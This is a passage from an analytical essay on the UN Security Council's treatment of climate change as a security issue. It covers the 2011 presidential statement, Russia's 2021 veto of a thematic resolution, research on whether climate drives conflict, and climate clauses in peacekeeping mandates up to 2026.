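The statement makes its only request in the last paragraph, where the Council asks the Secretary-General to include in his reporting "contextual information" on the possible security implications of climate change for matters already before the Council. The Council calls this information important when such issues drive conflict, hamper its missions or endanger the consolidation of peace.

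These conditions limited the request. The Secretary-General would add some material to reports he was already writing, instead of producing the regular climate report that some members had opposed. He could explain the effects of drought in Somalia and Sudan, which were on the Council's agenda, but the request gave him no occasion to report on Nauru or Tuvalu, which were not. The request was also slightly circular, because he would often need the information to learn whether climate change was driving a conflict.

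### How a determination reads

Four months earlier, a Council with the same fifteen members had adopted resolution 1973 of 17 March 2011, which determined that the situation in Libya was a threat to international peace and security and authorised force to protect civilians. China and Russia abstained. The presidential statement differs from that resolution on every point that matters under Article 39.

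| | Resolution 1973 on Libya | Statement on climate change |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council does | "Determining" | "expresses its concern" |
| Subject | The situation in Libya | "possible adverse effects of climate change" |
| Link to the threat | "continues to constitute" | "may, in the long run, aggravate" |
| Threat | "a threat to international peace and security" | "certain existing threats" |
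| What follows | Measures under Chapter VII | A request for information |

A determination has to identify an existing threat, and the Council did not do this for climate change, even in the strongest sentence of its 2011 presidential statement. The wording was weaker than that of the 1992 summit statement, which was not a determination either.

Headlines saying that the Council had declared climate change a threat to peace were therefore wrong. The mistake was easy to make because the United Nations put Ban's claim that climate change is such a threat directly below the headline about the Council's statement. Ban was giving his own opinion, and only the Council can make that determination.

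Summaries of Rice's speech could also mislead. UNifeed described her as complaining that the Council could not agree on climate change "as a threat to peace and security". But according to IISD's *UN Security Council Debates Security Impacts of Climate Change*, the United States had been seeking a statement that climate change had "the potential to impact international peace and security". If so, even the text Rice wanted would have stopped well short of a determination.

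### A foothold or a retreat

Several governments treated the statement as a beginning. Fiji's delegate said it "lays a solid platform for further work by the Council". Kenya's delegate took it as a sign that the Council was starting to understand how serious the problem was, though he wanted more than "a paper outcome". Spain's delegate was glad that members had "finally" agreed and hoped they would continue.

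Among outside observers, adelphi (2011), a German research institute that works on climate and conflict, published the most hopeful assessment. It quoted the view that the statement "paves the way for continuously and systematically addressing" the security implications of climate change in the Council. It also reported that the Council had agreed to address the impacts of climate change in future, but the Council had only asked for information, without promising to do anything with it.

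Others focused on how much the supporters had given up. Third World Network stressed that Russia had obtained a weaker text. Silke Weinlich of the German Development Institute asked whether the Council had its "head in the sand". Weinlich wrote in *Climate change before the UN Security Council* (2011) that the members had only "cautiously acknowledged" that climate change might affect security, and that speakers had seemed almost more interested in whether the Council was the right place for the discussion than in the dangers. The Center for Climate & Security expressed its reservation in the title of *UN Security Council Strengthens the Climate and Security Link (Sort Of)* (2011).

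Rice made her harsh remarks before the members had agreed on the text, so she was not judging it. Beck also spoke before the agreement, but he set a standard for judging the result. He called the Pacific proposals "modest" and asked the Council to adopt them "at a very minimum". The Council failed to meet that standard, because it appointed no special representative and requested no assessment of the UN's readiness.

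The argument that the 2011 statement gave climate change a foothold in the Council is based on procedure. In 2007 China had asked that the debate have no outcome documents and no follow-up. In 2011 China and Russia both consented to a document that included a continuing request to the Secretary-General. They could still quote the statement to argue that climate change belonged elsewhere, but it was now harder to argue that the Council should not consider it at all.

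The supporters gained very little on the question of whether climate change is a threat to the peace. The objectors accepted that the Council could receive information about climate change in conflicts it was already handling, but they kept out of the statement any suggestion that climate change was itself a reason for the Council to act. The statement's practical value would depend on what UN officials wrote in their reports on those conflicts, and on whether Council members used that information.

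## The 2021 draft resolution and Russia's veto

After its 2011 statement, the Council mentioned climate change in decisions on particular countries and regions but adopted nothing more on climate change itself. Supporters wanted a thematic resolution, which deals with a global problem instead of a single conflict. Germany drafted one in 2020 but never put it to a vote. Ireland and Niger put their version to a vote on 13 December 2021, and Russia vetoed it.

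### Germany's unused draft

Germany held an elected seat in 2019 and 2020 and developed its text with nine other members, which gave it one more vote than it needed. According to Clean Energy Wire's *US halts German Security Council push for UN climate conflict monitoring*, Germany wanted a UN mechanism to identify conflicts that climate change might cause and a special representative to report on them regularly. The Pacific islands had asked for such a representative in 2011.

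In the last year of Donald Trump's first presidency, the United States told Germany that it would veto the draft. China and Russia also opposed it, but the American threat led Germany to drop it, according to *Can the UN Security Council Agree on a Climate Security Resolution?* (Pradhan, Eberle and Gowan, 2021), written for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on conflicts. Germany settled for a high-level meeting in July 2020 and, with Niger, started an Informal Expert Group in which Council members discuss climate risks in places such as Somalia and South Sudan. The group has no formal status, and in 2021 Russia refused to attend even as an observer.

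Seventeen months after that meeting, the United States co-sponsored the Irish and Nigerien draft. It had a new president by then, though the evidence on climate and conflict had barely changed.

### The negotiations of autumn 2021

Ireland and Niger based their draft on the German text. With help from Norway and Kenya, they spent months discussing it with sympathetic members, twelve in all. China, India and Russia took no part in these talks. The sponsors gave the draft to the whole Council only at the end of September. They were in a hurry because Niger would hold the presidency in December and Brazil, a sceptic, would join the Council in January.

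All fifteen members negotiated the text once, on 11 October. China expressed "strong reservations" and Russia said it would not engage further, according to Security Council Report. On 29 November the sponsors placed the draft under silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. China, India and Russia objected in nearly identical letters. They wrote that there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns" and that the subject belonged to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, where every party has a say.

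The sponsors held several more meetings with the objectors, mainly to persuade them rather than to renegotiate the text, though they did remove a clause inviting the Secretary-General to consider appointing a special representative. On 9 December Russia circulated an alternative, a draft presidential statement on the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, which mentioned climate change among the region's problems. By the day of the vote, Russia, China and India were promoting a draft resolution on the Sahel instead. Most members refused to treat either text as a substitute for the sponsors' draft.

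Meanwhile, Ireland and Niger had invited all UN members to co-sponsor their draft, and 113 states did. Only one resolution in the Council's history had attracted more co-sponsors, a 2014 resolution on Ebola with 134, according to Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021). Support was strongest in Europe. Nearly two thirds of Latin American and Caribbean states co-sponsored the draft, as did 26 of the 54 African states.

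The list of co-sponsors also shows how far opinion had moved since 2007. It included Sudan, Qatar and Namibia, whose delegates had all argued then that climate change belonged in other forums, but not Egypt, Pakistan, South Africa or Venezuela.

### What the sponsors asked for

The text, published as the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2021), has a long preamble giving the Council's reasons and seventeen numbered paragraphs in which the Council would have acted. Most of the work would have fallen to the Secretary-General. The Council would have asked him to:

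- make climate-related security risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies;
- report within two years on how climate change was affecting security in countries and regions on the Council's agenda, and recommend what to do about it;
- include such information and recommendations in his regular reports, where relevant;
- improve the collection and analysis of data on the effects of climate change in wars and humanitarian emergencies;
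- check that peacekeeping staff had suitable training, without any new money for it.

In the 2011 statement the Council had asked him only for "contextual information", so the recommendations and the separate report were new.

The sponsors were more cautious about peace operations. They encouraged missions to consider climate change in their analysis "within their existing mandates" and to appoint specialists like the one already working in the UN mission in Somalia. They also encouraged governments to take climate risks into account in affected countries. The draft would not have obliged any country to cut its emissions, and the sponsors acknowledged the climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement as the primary forums for negotiating the world's response.

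The 2021 draft doesn't mention the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which mattered a great deal to developing countries. The Council had referred to it in 2011.

### Whether it declared a threat to the peace

The 2021 draft did not determine that climate change is a threat to the peace. It came closest in the preamble, which lists effects such as droughts, floods and rising seas. These can cause shortages and displacement, "potentially leading to social tension" and "posing a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". This wording is stronger than that of 2011 because it no longer confines the harm to "the long run" and includes "future conflicts" as well as existing threats. But the preamble describes only a risk, and Article 39 requires the Council to find that a threat exists.

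The problem is the sentence's wording, not its position, since the Council often makes determinations in a preamble, as it did for Libya in 2011. The draft does not contain the word "determining" or the phrase "Chapter VII". "Threat" occurs only in passing, for instance where the sponsors welcomed regional responses to "climate-related security threats". Only the last paragraph begins with "Decides", and in it the Council would have decided to "remain actively seized of this matter", a stock phrase meaning that it will keep a subject under consideration.

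Some journalists overstated the draft. *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* (Peltz, 2021), an Associated Press report, described it as "casting climate change as a threat to international peace and security". Many supporters believed this, and some said so during the meeting, but it is too strong as a description of the text. *Russia blocks UN resolution on climate change fearing unwarranted western intervention* (Goswami, 2021) went further, stating that Russia had stopped the UN from resolving to "define" climate change as such a threat, although the draft contained no such definition.

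The UN press office made a more confusing mistake when it wrote twice, in *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, that the Council had rejected the draft under Chapter VII. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), the president put the draft to the vote and announced the result without mentioning Chapter VII. The press office's wording would make little sense even if the draft had invoked Chapter VII, because the Council uses none of its powers when it rejects a text. The press summary is marked as not an official record, and it has at least one other error, giving the number of co-sponsors as 131 where the Irish ambassador said 113.

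It was a Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyanskiy, who talked about Chapter VII. Two weeks before the vote, he warned reporters that bringing climate change to the Council and trying to use mechanisms such as Chapter VII "might be very dangerous", as UNifeed's *UN / Russian Ambassador Polyanskiy* (2021) records.

### Russia's explanation of its vote

Twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Thirteen of the fifteen members spoke at the meeting. France and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines voted in favour without explaining why.

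Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected to "a generic, automatic connection" between climate change and international security. He said that wars have specific causes that differ from place to place, and that blaming the climate suits governments that helped start those wars or don't want to pay for development. He also doubted that peacekeepers could assess the effects of climate change after a short training course. This was a reasonable practical worry, though the sponsors had also asked for better data and more work with scientists.

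He mainly feared intervention. He called the approach "a ticking time bomb" because climate change affects the whole world, so anyone could use it to put almost any country on the Council's agenda. In a statement that day, quoted in Interfax's *Russia votes against draft UN resolution on climate* (2021), the Russian mission added that Western states wanted "leverage" over how countries fulfil their climate commitments.

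Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, said that the draft was about conflicts already on the agenda, "no more, no less". That limit applied to the two-year report but not to the paragraph on the UN's conflict-prevention strategies, so Nebenzia had some basis for his concern. But the Council can already put a country on its agenda with nine votes, which no member can veto, and the draft would at most have made doing so easier to justify. Russia could still have vetoed any sanctions or use of force. Countries with neither a veto nor an ally that has one had more to fear from this argument than Russia did.

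After the vote, Nebenzia asked about "the 80 countries that did not support the draft resolution", a number he got by subtracting the co-sponsors from the UN's 193 members. It is not known how many of the 80 opposed the draft. They include France, Kenya and Vietnam, which had just voted for it, and Crisis Group reports that other countries tried to co-sponsor it after the deadline.

### India and China on development and emitters' duties

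India's T.S. Tirumurti based his case on fairness. He said rich countries had caused most of the problem, had "fallen well short of their promises" to pay for dealing with it, and now wanted to distract attention from this by talking about security. He called for a trillion dollars in climate finance. Under the climate convention every country takes part and decisions need consensus, while in the Security Council "a few States will have a free hand". He pointed out that several of those states were among the largest historical emitters.

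He also asked what the Council could do under the draft that countries could not do under the climate convention. The convention, however, doesn't run peacekeeping missions or report on civil wars, and Tirumurti conceded that climate change "may even have exacerbated conflicts in the Sahel". His case was stronger as a prediction that the Council would later take over decisions about emissions and money. The draft would not have moved any of those decisions to the Council, but governments that feared such a move had little reason to support a first step towards it.

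China's Zhang Jun said that climate change could affect peace and security, but that how it did so was "far from clear". He complained, correctly, that the sponsors had ignored common but differentiated responsibilities. He then proposed that the Council set up a mechanism to make developed countries keep their climate promises, and that the Secretary-General appoint an envoy for climate finance. This contradicted the argument that the Council was the wrong forum, and Crisis Group took it as a dig at the Western sponsors rather than a serious proposal.

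China abstained, although it had signed one of the three letters. Other members, apparently including the United States, had warned China that voting against the draft would damage its reputation for leadership on climate change. Zhang also said that the Council should continue to deal with climate change in particular countries, so he was objecting more to a general text than to the subject.

### The supporters' explanations

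Niger's Abdou Abarry gave the best reply to the objection that climate change belongs in another forum. If the existence of another organisation keeps a subject out of the Council, he asked, why had the Council adopted resolutions on COVID-19 when there was a World Health Organization? Vietnam's delegate also argued, in legal terms, that the climate convention is the primary forum for negotiating climate action but does not prevent the Council from addressing the security side.

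Other supporters stressed that the draft asked for little. Linda Thomas-Greenfield of the United States called it a "small, practical and necessary step", and Britain's Barbara Woodward thought more frequent reports would be "a good start". Norway's Mona Juul said the aim was to take account of climate change in peace work, not to take over the tasks of other UN bodies. Mexico's delegate repeated his country's opposition to the veto, which it had held since 1945.

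A few speakers went further than the draft. Estonia's delegate called the effects of a changing climate "a clear and serious threat" to peace. Byrne Nason spoke of "a real and present threat", and Tunisia's delegate of a threat to collective security. These speakers might well have voted for a determination that climate change is a threat to the peace, but none was put to a vote.

Kenya's Martin Kimani gave the most critical speech of anyone who voted in favour. He said that at the Glasgow climate summit a month earlier, rich countries had gone back on their commitments, and that some of them were now the draft's strongest supporters. He wondered what they hoped to achieve in New York that they could not have promised in Glasgow. Kenya had declined to co-sponsor the draft because it wanted consensus. If the Council was going to deal with wars that climate change had made worse, he said, it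 should have "the moral courage to also deal with the major emitters". His position was close to that of India, which voted against the draft.

### Whether the evidence was too thin

Byrne Nason told the Council that the data linking climate change to insecurity was "compelling". The three objectors had written that the data did not justify "equating" the two. The sponsors had not equated them, so the fair test is whether the link was strong enough to justify what the sponsors asked for.

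*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) is the most useful study from before the vote. Researchers had been contradicting each other on the subject for a decade, so Mach and colleagues used expert elicitation, in which specialists state their judgements as probabilities and explain them. They chose eleven experienced and highly cited scholars from several disciplines who had previously reached different conclusions. Each scholar gave an interview of six to eight hours, and the group then spent two days in discussion. They considered only organised armed conflict within countries, not wars between states.

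All eleven agreed that climate had affected such conflicts. Their best estimates were that it had influenced 3 to 20 per cent of conflict risk over the past century. On average, they thought it had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of conflicts. They put the probability of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13 per cent with about 2°C of warming and 26 per cent with about 4°C, assuming societies stay as they are now. Individual estimates for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

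They also agreed that other causes mattered much more. From a list of sixteen, they picked out poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as especially influential. They ranked climate low and were less certain about its influence than about any other factor's. They had low confidence in their understanding of how climate leads to conflict, which is close to what Zhang told the Council.

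These numbers are the opinions of only eleven experts, but their agreement on both points is meaningful because they had disagreed with one another in print. A more serious problem, which Hulme raises in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, is that the study is ambiguous about whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. The experts counted natural variations in the weather, including droughts that might have happened without any emissions. The Council therefore can't use the estimates for the past century to determine how much conflict the major emitters have caused.

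The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its own judgement in 2022. It came out after the vote, but the IPCC's *Technical Summary* covers research accepted for publication by September 2021, so it is a good guide to what delegates could have known. The panel judged that climate's influence on conflict was "relatively weak" compared with socioeconomic factors, a finding that Dutta Gupta, Gilmore and colleagues quote and that the panel held with high confidence, according to The Quint. It also expected more warming to change this. At higher temperatures, extreme weather "will increasingly affect violent intrastate conflict", in the passage quoted in NUPI's *Should the Security Council Engage with Implications of Climate Change?*

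Newer research has added detail to the earlier findings without overturning them. The Joint Research Centre's *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a briefing for the European Commission by two co-authors of the 2019 study, concludes with high confidence that climate shocks have little influence on conflict by themselves. With medium confidence, it finds that the evidence is more consistent for climate shocks changing the course of a conflict than for their starting one, and that they matter more for local violence than for major wars. The evidence on wars between states is weaker still. The briefing also rejects the popular theory that drought was a major cause of the Syrian civil war, because the protests were about politics and the war grew out of the government's brutal response.

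Statisticians and a climate scientist at Rice University compared more than 500 outbreaks of armed conflict between 1950 and 2023 with El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes the weather around the world. The risk of conflict was higher in El Niño years than in the opposite phase, mainly in places that El Niño makes drier, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*. This is good evidence that drought can raise the risk of conflict. But El Niño is a natural cycle, and one of the researchers, Frederi Viens, said the team could not say "definitively that climate causes conflict".

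The sponsors' preamble listed "large scale displacement" among the steps from climate change to conflict, a link that speakers had relied on since 2007 but that now looks doubtful. In *A Systematic Review of Statistical Evidence on Climate-Related Migration, Immobility, and Conflict*, Merschroth, Lohr and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 statistical studies and found no general effect of displacement on conflict, though they also found large gaps in the evidence. The Joint Research Centre's briefing makes an exception for herding regions such as the Sahel, the region Niger's ambassador had talked about.

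The objectors were wrong if they meant that a link had no scientific basis, and the uncertainty they pointed to was a reason to ask for more data and a report. They would have had a better case against particular phrases. Experts rank climate low among the causes of conflict, so it is hard to justify making it "a central component" of conflict prevention. "A key risk to global peace" is also a bold description of something that mostly affects local violence in poor and badly governed places. A determination that climate change is a threat to the peace would have needed much stronger evidence than the draft did.

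### An avoidable confrontation?

Neither Russia nor China said publicly before the vote what it would do, but Russia seems to have indicated privately that it would veto the draft, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022). France feared that a veto would set back the Council's work on climate change and urged Ireland to avoid a confrontation. The United States seems to have preferred a tougher line. In *Time for the UN Security Council to Act on Climate Security* (2021), Crisis Group had advised states to support the draft "notwithstanding a possible veto".

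Florian Krampe and Cedric de Coning were among the critics, writing a commentary for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2021), within days of the vote. They thought it had been important to propose the resolution, but they called the veto predictable and asked what the sponsors had gained. In their view, supporters and opponents had "largely been talking past each other", with few attempts to address Russia's concerns. They feared that the defeat would make the objectors more stubborn about climate language in decisions on single countries. They also pointed out that agreement with Russia was possible, since it had just accepted a decision on climate change in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a regional body that works by consensus.

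Byrne Nason said that Ireland and Niger "did not set out on the process thinking we would see a veto" and had expected the evidence to bring members together. She still thought they had been right to go ahead, because the 113 co-sponsors showed what most of the UN's members expected of the Council. Abarry said that blocking a text with a veto could not hide the reality his country lived in.

Russia had never vetoed a thematic resolution before, and in October Pradhan and colleagues thought it might abstain if China did. China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. Better drafting probably would not have helped, since Russia objected to any general resolution on the subject, and the sponsors' one large concession, dropping the special representative, did not change its vote. Ireland and Niger could have avoided the veto only by abandoning the vote, as Germany had done the year before, or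 by accepting a text about the Sahel.

Dropping the vote would have had a drawback too. Germany never forced a vote in 2020, so no government had to defend its opposition in a recorded vote. In 2021 the sponsors got twelve votes in favor on the record and learned that China would not block such a resolution alone, but they also gave Russia a precedent for vetoing one.

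## Climate clauses in decisions on single countries, 2017 to 2026

Russia was willing to accept a mention of climate change in a text on a single region. In December 2021, as an alternative to the general resolution it vetoed, it proposed a presidential statement on the Sahel that mentioned the effects of "environmental deterioration, including climate change" on the region's stability. Russia took most of the language from earlier Council decisions, according to Security Council Report. By then the Council had been putting similar sentences into decisions on particular countries and regions for almost five years. Supporters of Council action made more progress this way than with general texts, partly because members did not have to agree on whether climate change is a threat to the peace.

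### Resolution 2349 on the Lake Chad Basin

The Council adopted resolution 2349 unanimously on 31 March 2017, a few weeks after its members visited the Lake Chad Basin, a region shared by Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Nigeria. Most of the text concerns the armed group Boko Haram and the hunger and displacement its attacks had caused.

In paragraph 26 of *Resolution 2349* (2017), under the heading "Root Causes and Development", the UN Security Council "Recognises the adverse effects of climate change and ecological changes among other factors" on the region's stability. It says these effects occur through water scarcity, drought, desertification, land degradation and food insecurity. It also stresses that governments and the United Nations need to assess these risks properly and plan how to manage them.

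The 2017 paragraph is firmer than the 2011 presidential statement, in which the Council worried about "possible" effects "in the long run". It treats the effects as real and present in a particular place. But "among other factors" makes climate change one of several causes, and "stability" is not a term from Article 39. The paragraph also creates no duty, since the Council only emphasises a need and sets no deadline for meeting it.

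In the preamble to resolution 2349, the Council called terrorism "one of the most serious threats to international peace and security" and recognised the threat from Boko Haram and the Islamic State group. It did not use such language about the droughts.

UN officials were slow to act on the paragraph. According to SIPRI, Sweden's ambassador, Olof Skoog, complained to the Council in September 2017 that the Secretary-General's report lacked follow-up on climate change.

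### How the wording spread

In January 2018 the Council used similar wording in a presidential statement on West Africa and the Sahel, again recognising effects of climate change on stability. Climate Home News' *Climate change affecting stability across West Africa and Sahel* overstated this by reporting that the Council had identified climate change as "a driver of conflict" there.

Later that year the Council began adding climate clauses to mandates, the resolutions that set the tasks of UN peace operations. In 2021 it used such language outside Africa for the first time, according to Security Council Report. By 2022 the clauses followed a common pattern, but diplomats had negotiated the differences between them word by word.

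| Mandate in 2022 | What the Council says climate change affects | What it wants done |
|---|---|---|
| South Sudan (resolution 2625) | The humanitarian situation and stability | Risk assessments by the government and the UN, including some by the mission itself |
| Iraq (2631) | Drought, desertification, the humanitarian situation and "any existing instability" | Assessments by the government, with UN support if Iraq requests it |
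| Mali (2640) | "Security and stability" | Risk assessment and management by the government and the UN |
| Somalia (2657) | Stability | Attention to climate change in UN and Somali programmes, including through risk assessments |
| Central African Republic (2659) | The stability of the wider region | An assessment by the UN and long-term strategies by governments and the UN |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo (2666) | Stability | No new assessment; the Council welcomes the country's own strategies |

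In each of these clauses the Council also names other causes, such as natural disasters. It is most explicit about climate change as a threat multiplier in the Iraqi clause, where it says the effects of climate change can "aggravate" existing instability.

Only the Malian clause connects climate change with "security". Brazil's delegate objected to any direct causal link between climate change and the violence in Mali, and India's objected to an "artificial link" without firm scientific support, but both voted for the resolution. When the Council negotiated a presidential statement on Africa two months later, some members refused to say that climate change affected the "security" of African states, and the Council settled on "stability" and "food security". Those members resisted the word because security is the Council's job, so using it would make it easier to argue for further action.

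Some of these resolutions contain a determination that a threat to the peace exists. In resolution 2625, for instance, the Council determined that the situation in South Sudan continued to be a threat to international peace and security, and it acted under Chapter VII. The climate clause is in the same preamble, but the determination covers the situation as a whole, and the Council could have made it without mentioning the climate. The Council has never made such a determination about a country like Tuvalu, where rising seas are the main danger and there is no war.

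### South Sudan: from a remark to a task

When the Council renewed the mandate of the UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS) in March 2021, it mentioned climate change only in the preamble. The United States, which as penholder drafts the Council's texts on South Sudan, wanted to go further in 2022.

One proposal would have had the mission help develop measures against extreme weather that might worsen violence between communities. Brazil, China, India and Russia had it removed, apparently in part because it linked climate change directly to security. Despite objections, the United States kept a milder addition that told the mission to provide "gender-sensitive risk assessments on the adverse effects of climate change" as part of its work to make humanitarian aid possible. This put climate change among the mission's tasks for the first time, but under humanitarian aid rather than the protection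 of civilians or the peace process.

Thirteen members voted for the resolution, and China and Russia abstained. China's delegate argued that the UN's humanitarian office or its development staff in the country should assess the effects of climate change, and that the mission should get no extra staff or money for this work. China also had other objections, including to human rights language, so it is hard to say how much the climate clause influenced its vote. Russia's delegate did not mention climate change.

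By the end of 2022 UNMISS had dedicated staff for climate and security. Such advisers analyse climate risks for the mission's leaders, coordinate with other UN agencies and help the host government respond. Their work expanded what the mission could know, but its effect on operations is much harder to show. Security Council Report's 2022 review describes new staff, analysis and training, but gives no example of a patrol or a local peace agreement that turned out differently because of them.

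By April 2026 the mission had fewer people to act on warnings. It had 8,989 troops, about half of the 17,000 the Council had authorised, and budget cuts had weakened its early-warning work, according to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2026).

### Advisers, experts and pledges

The advisers depend on a small team called the UN Climate Security Mechanism. The UN's political department, development programme and environment programme set it up in 2018 to study how climate change affects security and to help UN staff use the results. Sweden prompted its creation, according to de Coning and Krampe's *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council agenda*, and the peacekeeping department joined in late 2021.

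The Mechanism relies on voluntary contributions, so it can expand without a Council vote but has no secure budget. During 2022 its field projects increased from eight to twelve. At the end of that year, five UN missions or regional offices had staff for climate and security, and the Mechanism was preparing a two-year training programme for peace operations.

The Informal Expert Group, which Germany and Niger started in 2020, tries to influence the mandates before members negotiate them. It met three times in 2021 and six times in 2022, usually to hear from a senior UN official about a month before the Council was due to renew a mission. Russia did not attend in 2022 and India came only sporadically, so the group mostly informed members who already supported its work.

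Its members have since visited regions it discusses. They went to Nigeria in 2024 and spent six days in Chad in December 2025, according to Building Trust, a website about Slovenia's term on the Council.

In 2023, Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates added a third form of cooperation, a list of joint pledges for Council members. Signatories promise to hold at least one meeting on climate and security during their term, to invite expert speakers and to "strive to integrate language" on the subject into Council texts. They also make joint statements to the press before meetings on countries such as Yemen and Afghanistan.

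The United States joined the signatories in 2023 and was still one of the fourteen current and incoming members that signed the version sent to the Council in *Letter dated 30 December 2024 from the Permanent Representative of Malta* (Frazier, 2024). The signatories cite the Council's "recognition that climate change can aggravate existing threats to international peace and security" but leave out most of the doubt that the Council expressed in its 2011 statement.

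### What the veto changed

The number of Council decisions referring to climate-related shocks and stressors peaked at 20 in 2021, the year of the veto, according to the UN Climate Security Mechanism's *Tracking the Security Council's Practice on Climate, Peace and Security*. The cumulative total has since passed 100, including mandates for 18 missions, ten of which were still active when the UN published the figures. UN staff compiled the list by searching for 25 terms, so it is broader than a count of texts that say "climate change".

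Security Council Report used that narrower test for 2022 and listed nine resolutions and one presidential statement, ten decisions in all. The difference between 20 and ten therefore doesn't prove that the number halved. The fall in presidential statements is clearer, from four that mentioned climate change in 2021 to one in 2022.

After the veto, Crisis Group reported the same fear about the country clauses as Krampe and de Coning. It reasoned that the objectors would not want to create precedents for another general resolution. The objectors did resist new language, but most existing clauses in peacekeeping mandates survived. According to Security Council Report, this is because permanent members don't want to veto a whole peace operation over a point they consider secondary. Members are readier to block a presidential statement because it usually matters less on the ground. In 2022, disputes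 over climate language were the main reason the Council failed to agree on statements about West Africa, Central Africa and cooperation with the African Union.

In December 2022, India wanted a statement on counter-terrorism, and Gabon asked for it to mention climate change. India apparently agreed to stop opposing Gabon's own statement on the African Union, which mentioned climate change, and Gabon withdrew its request in return. The Council adopted India's statement, but Russia then objected to Gabon's, which remained blocked.

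Members also weakened or avoided climate language in resolutions, including those on Somalia and Afghanistan. When the Council renewed its mission in Somalia in October 2022, it left out an earlier request that the Secretary-General report on programmes there to address climate change. It kept the call for risk assessments but no longer had a regular way to learn whether anyone had carried them out.

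Norway first proposed that the UN mission in Afghanistan report on climate-related security risks, and then on the effects of climate change. Brazil and India still objected. The United Arab Emirates suggested "drought" instead, and the Council adopted it. Two years later, the countries behind the joint pledges welcomed the "upcoming deployment" of a climate, peace and security adviser to the mission, so the UN had evidently planned the work without the climate wording.

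### The American reversal

In 2022 the United States used its position as penholder to expand the South Sudan climate clause. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, it tried to remove the clause's reference to climate change. Its first draft for the 2025 renewal replaced "climate change" with "environmental change" or "natural disasters", according to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2025). The five European members objected, as did Algeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia and Guyana, and the United States restored the old wording before the vote in May.

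The next attempt to remove "climate change" succeeded. In resolution 2820, adopted on 30 April 2026, the Council referred instead to "environmental change, flooding and drought". France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia had asked to restore the term, with support from others including Britain, Colombia and Panama, but the United States apparently refused.

These seven countries had enough votes to insist. The resolution passed with thirteen in favour and two abstentions, so if all seven had abstained, it would have received only six votes and failed. But that would have put the mission at risk. Reluctance to endanger a peace operation had earlier kept China and Russia from blocking climate clauses, and in 2026 it also kept supporters of those clauses from blocking an American draft.

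They also had more urgent priorities. The United States wanted to cut the troop ceiling to 7,000 and narrow the mission's political role. Other members got the ceiling raised to 12,500 and restored some of the political tasks, along with the mission's advisers on protecting women and children.

Peacekeepers in South Sudan have to deal with floods and droughts, so the new wording may make little difference to their work. It matters more for the Council's record, because a clause about a local disaster such as a flood does not identify a global cause that might also concern the Council elsewhere.

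Three months earlier, Helene Maria Kyed and Justine Chambers of the Danish Institute for International Studies had recommended a similar choice of words in some cases. In a brief excerpted in the Planetary Security Initiative's *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), they advised supporters to defend existing clauses and not to pursue another general resolution. They suggested that where the term "climate change" met political resistance, naming floods, droughts or food shortages might let missions continue the work. This is sensible advice for a mission that needs an adviser, but it gives up some of the recognition that the small island states had sought since 2007.

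### Recent meetings

By November 2025 the United States no longer backed the joint pledges, but nine Council members still did. Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025) listed China, Russia and the United States as having strong reservations about the Council's work on climate change. France and Britain were the only permanent members it listed as supporters. The 2011 presidential statement was still the Council's only formal outcome on climate change in general. De Coning and Krampe had expected the 2021 veto to delay a thematic resolution by "another year or two".

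Sierra Leone held a formal meeting on climate and conflict on 6 November 2025 under the agenda item "Threats to international peace and security", a standard heading that doesn't mean the Council has determined that a threat exists. According to the UN summary, the American delegate said the Council should get "back to basics" and concentrate on work directly related to peace and security. Russia's delegate repeated that science did not support the link between climate and conflict, and warned of interference in countries' internal affairs. China's delegate was more flexible, saying the Council could examine climate and security "on a case-by-case basis" in conflicts already on its agenda, which is roughly how the country clauses work.

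Much of the meeting was about the damage war does to the environment. Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, said that Gaza had lost 97 per cent of its tree crops since 2023, and several members discussed attacks on water supplies in Sudan and Ukraine. This subject is easier for the Council to handle than climate change because it concerns wars already on the agenda and armies under someone's command.

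Denmark, one of the nine remaining signatories, held the presidency in August 2026. Its ambassador named the effects of climate change on peace and security as one of Denmark's priorities, according to WFUNA's *Civil Society Dialogue with H.E. Christina Markus Lassen, Permanent Representative of Denmark*. But the only signature event listed in Security Council Report's *Security Council Programme of Work for August 2026* (2026) was an open debate on food crises.

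## The 2014 Ebola resolution: a threat declared without a culprit

On 18 September 2014 the Security Council determined that an Ebola outbreak was a threat to the peace. No state or armed group was spreading the disease. "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries," Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council that day.

In resolution 2177, the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, even though it had no culprit. The lack of a culprit therefore can't by itself explain why the Council never made such a determination about climate change. Three years before the Ebola resolution, the same five permanent members had agreed to say only that climate change might "aggravate" existing threats "in the long run".

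### The outbreak in August and September

The outbreak began in Guinea in late 2013 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, called it "totally out of control" on 20 June 2014. The Council discussed it briefly in July, but most governments still saw it as a health crisis, according to Security Council Report. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared an international emergency on 8 August.

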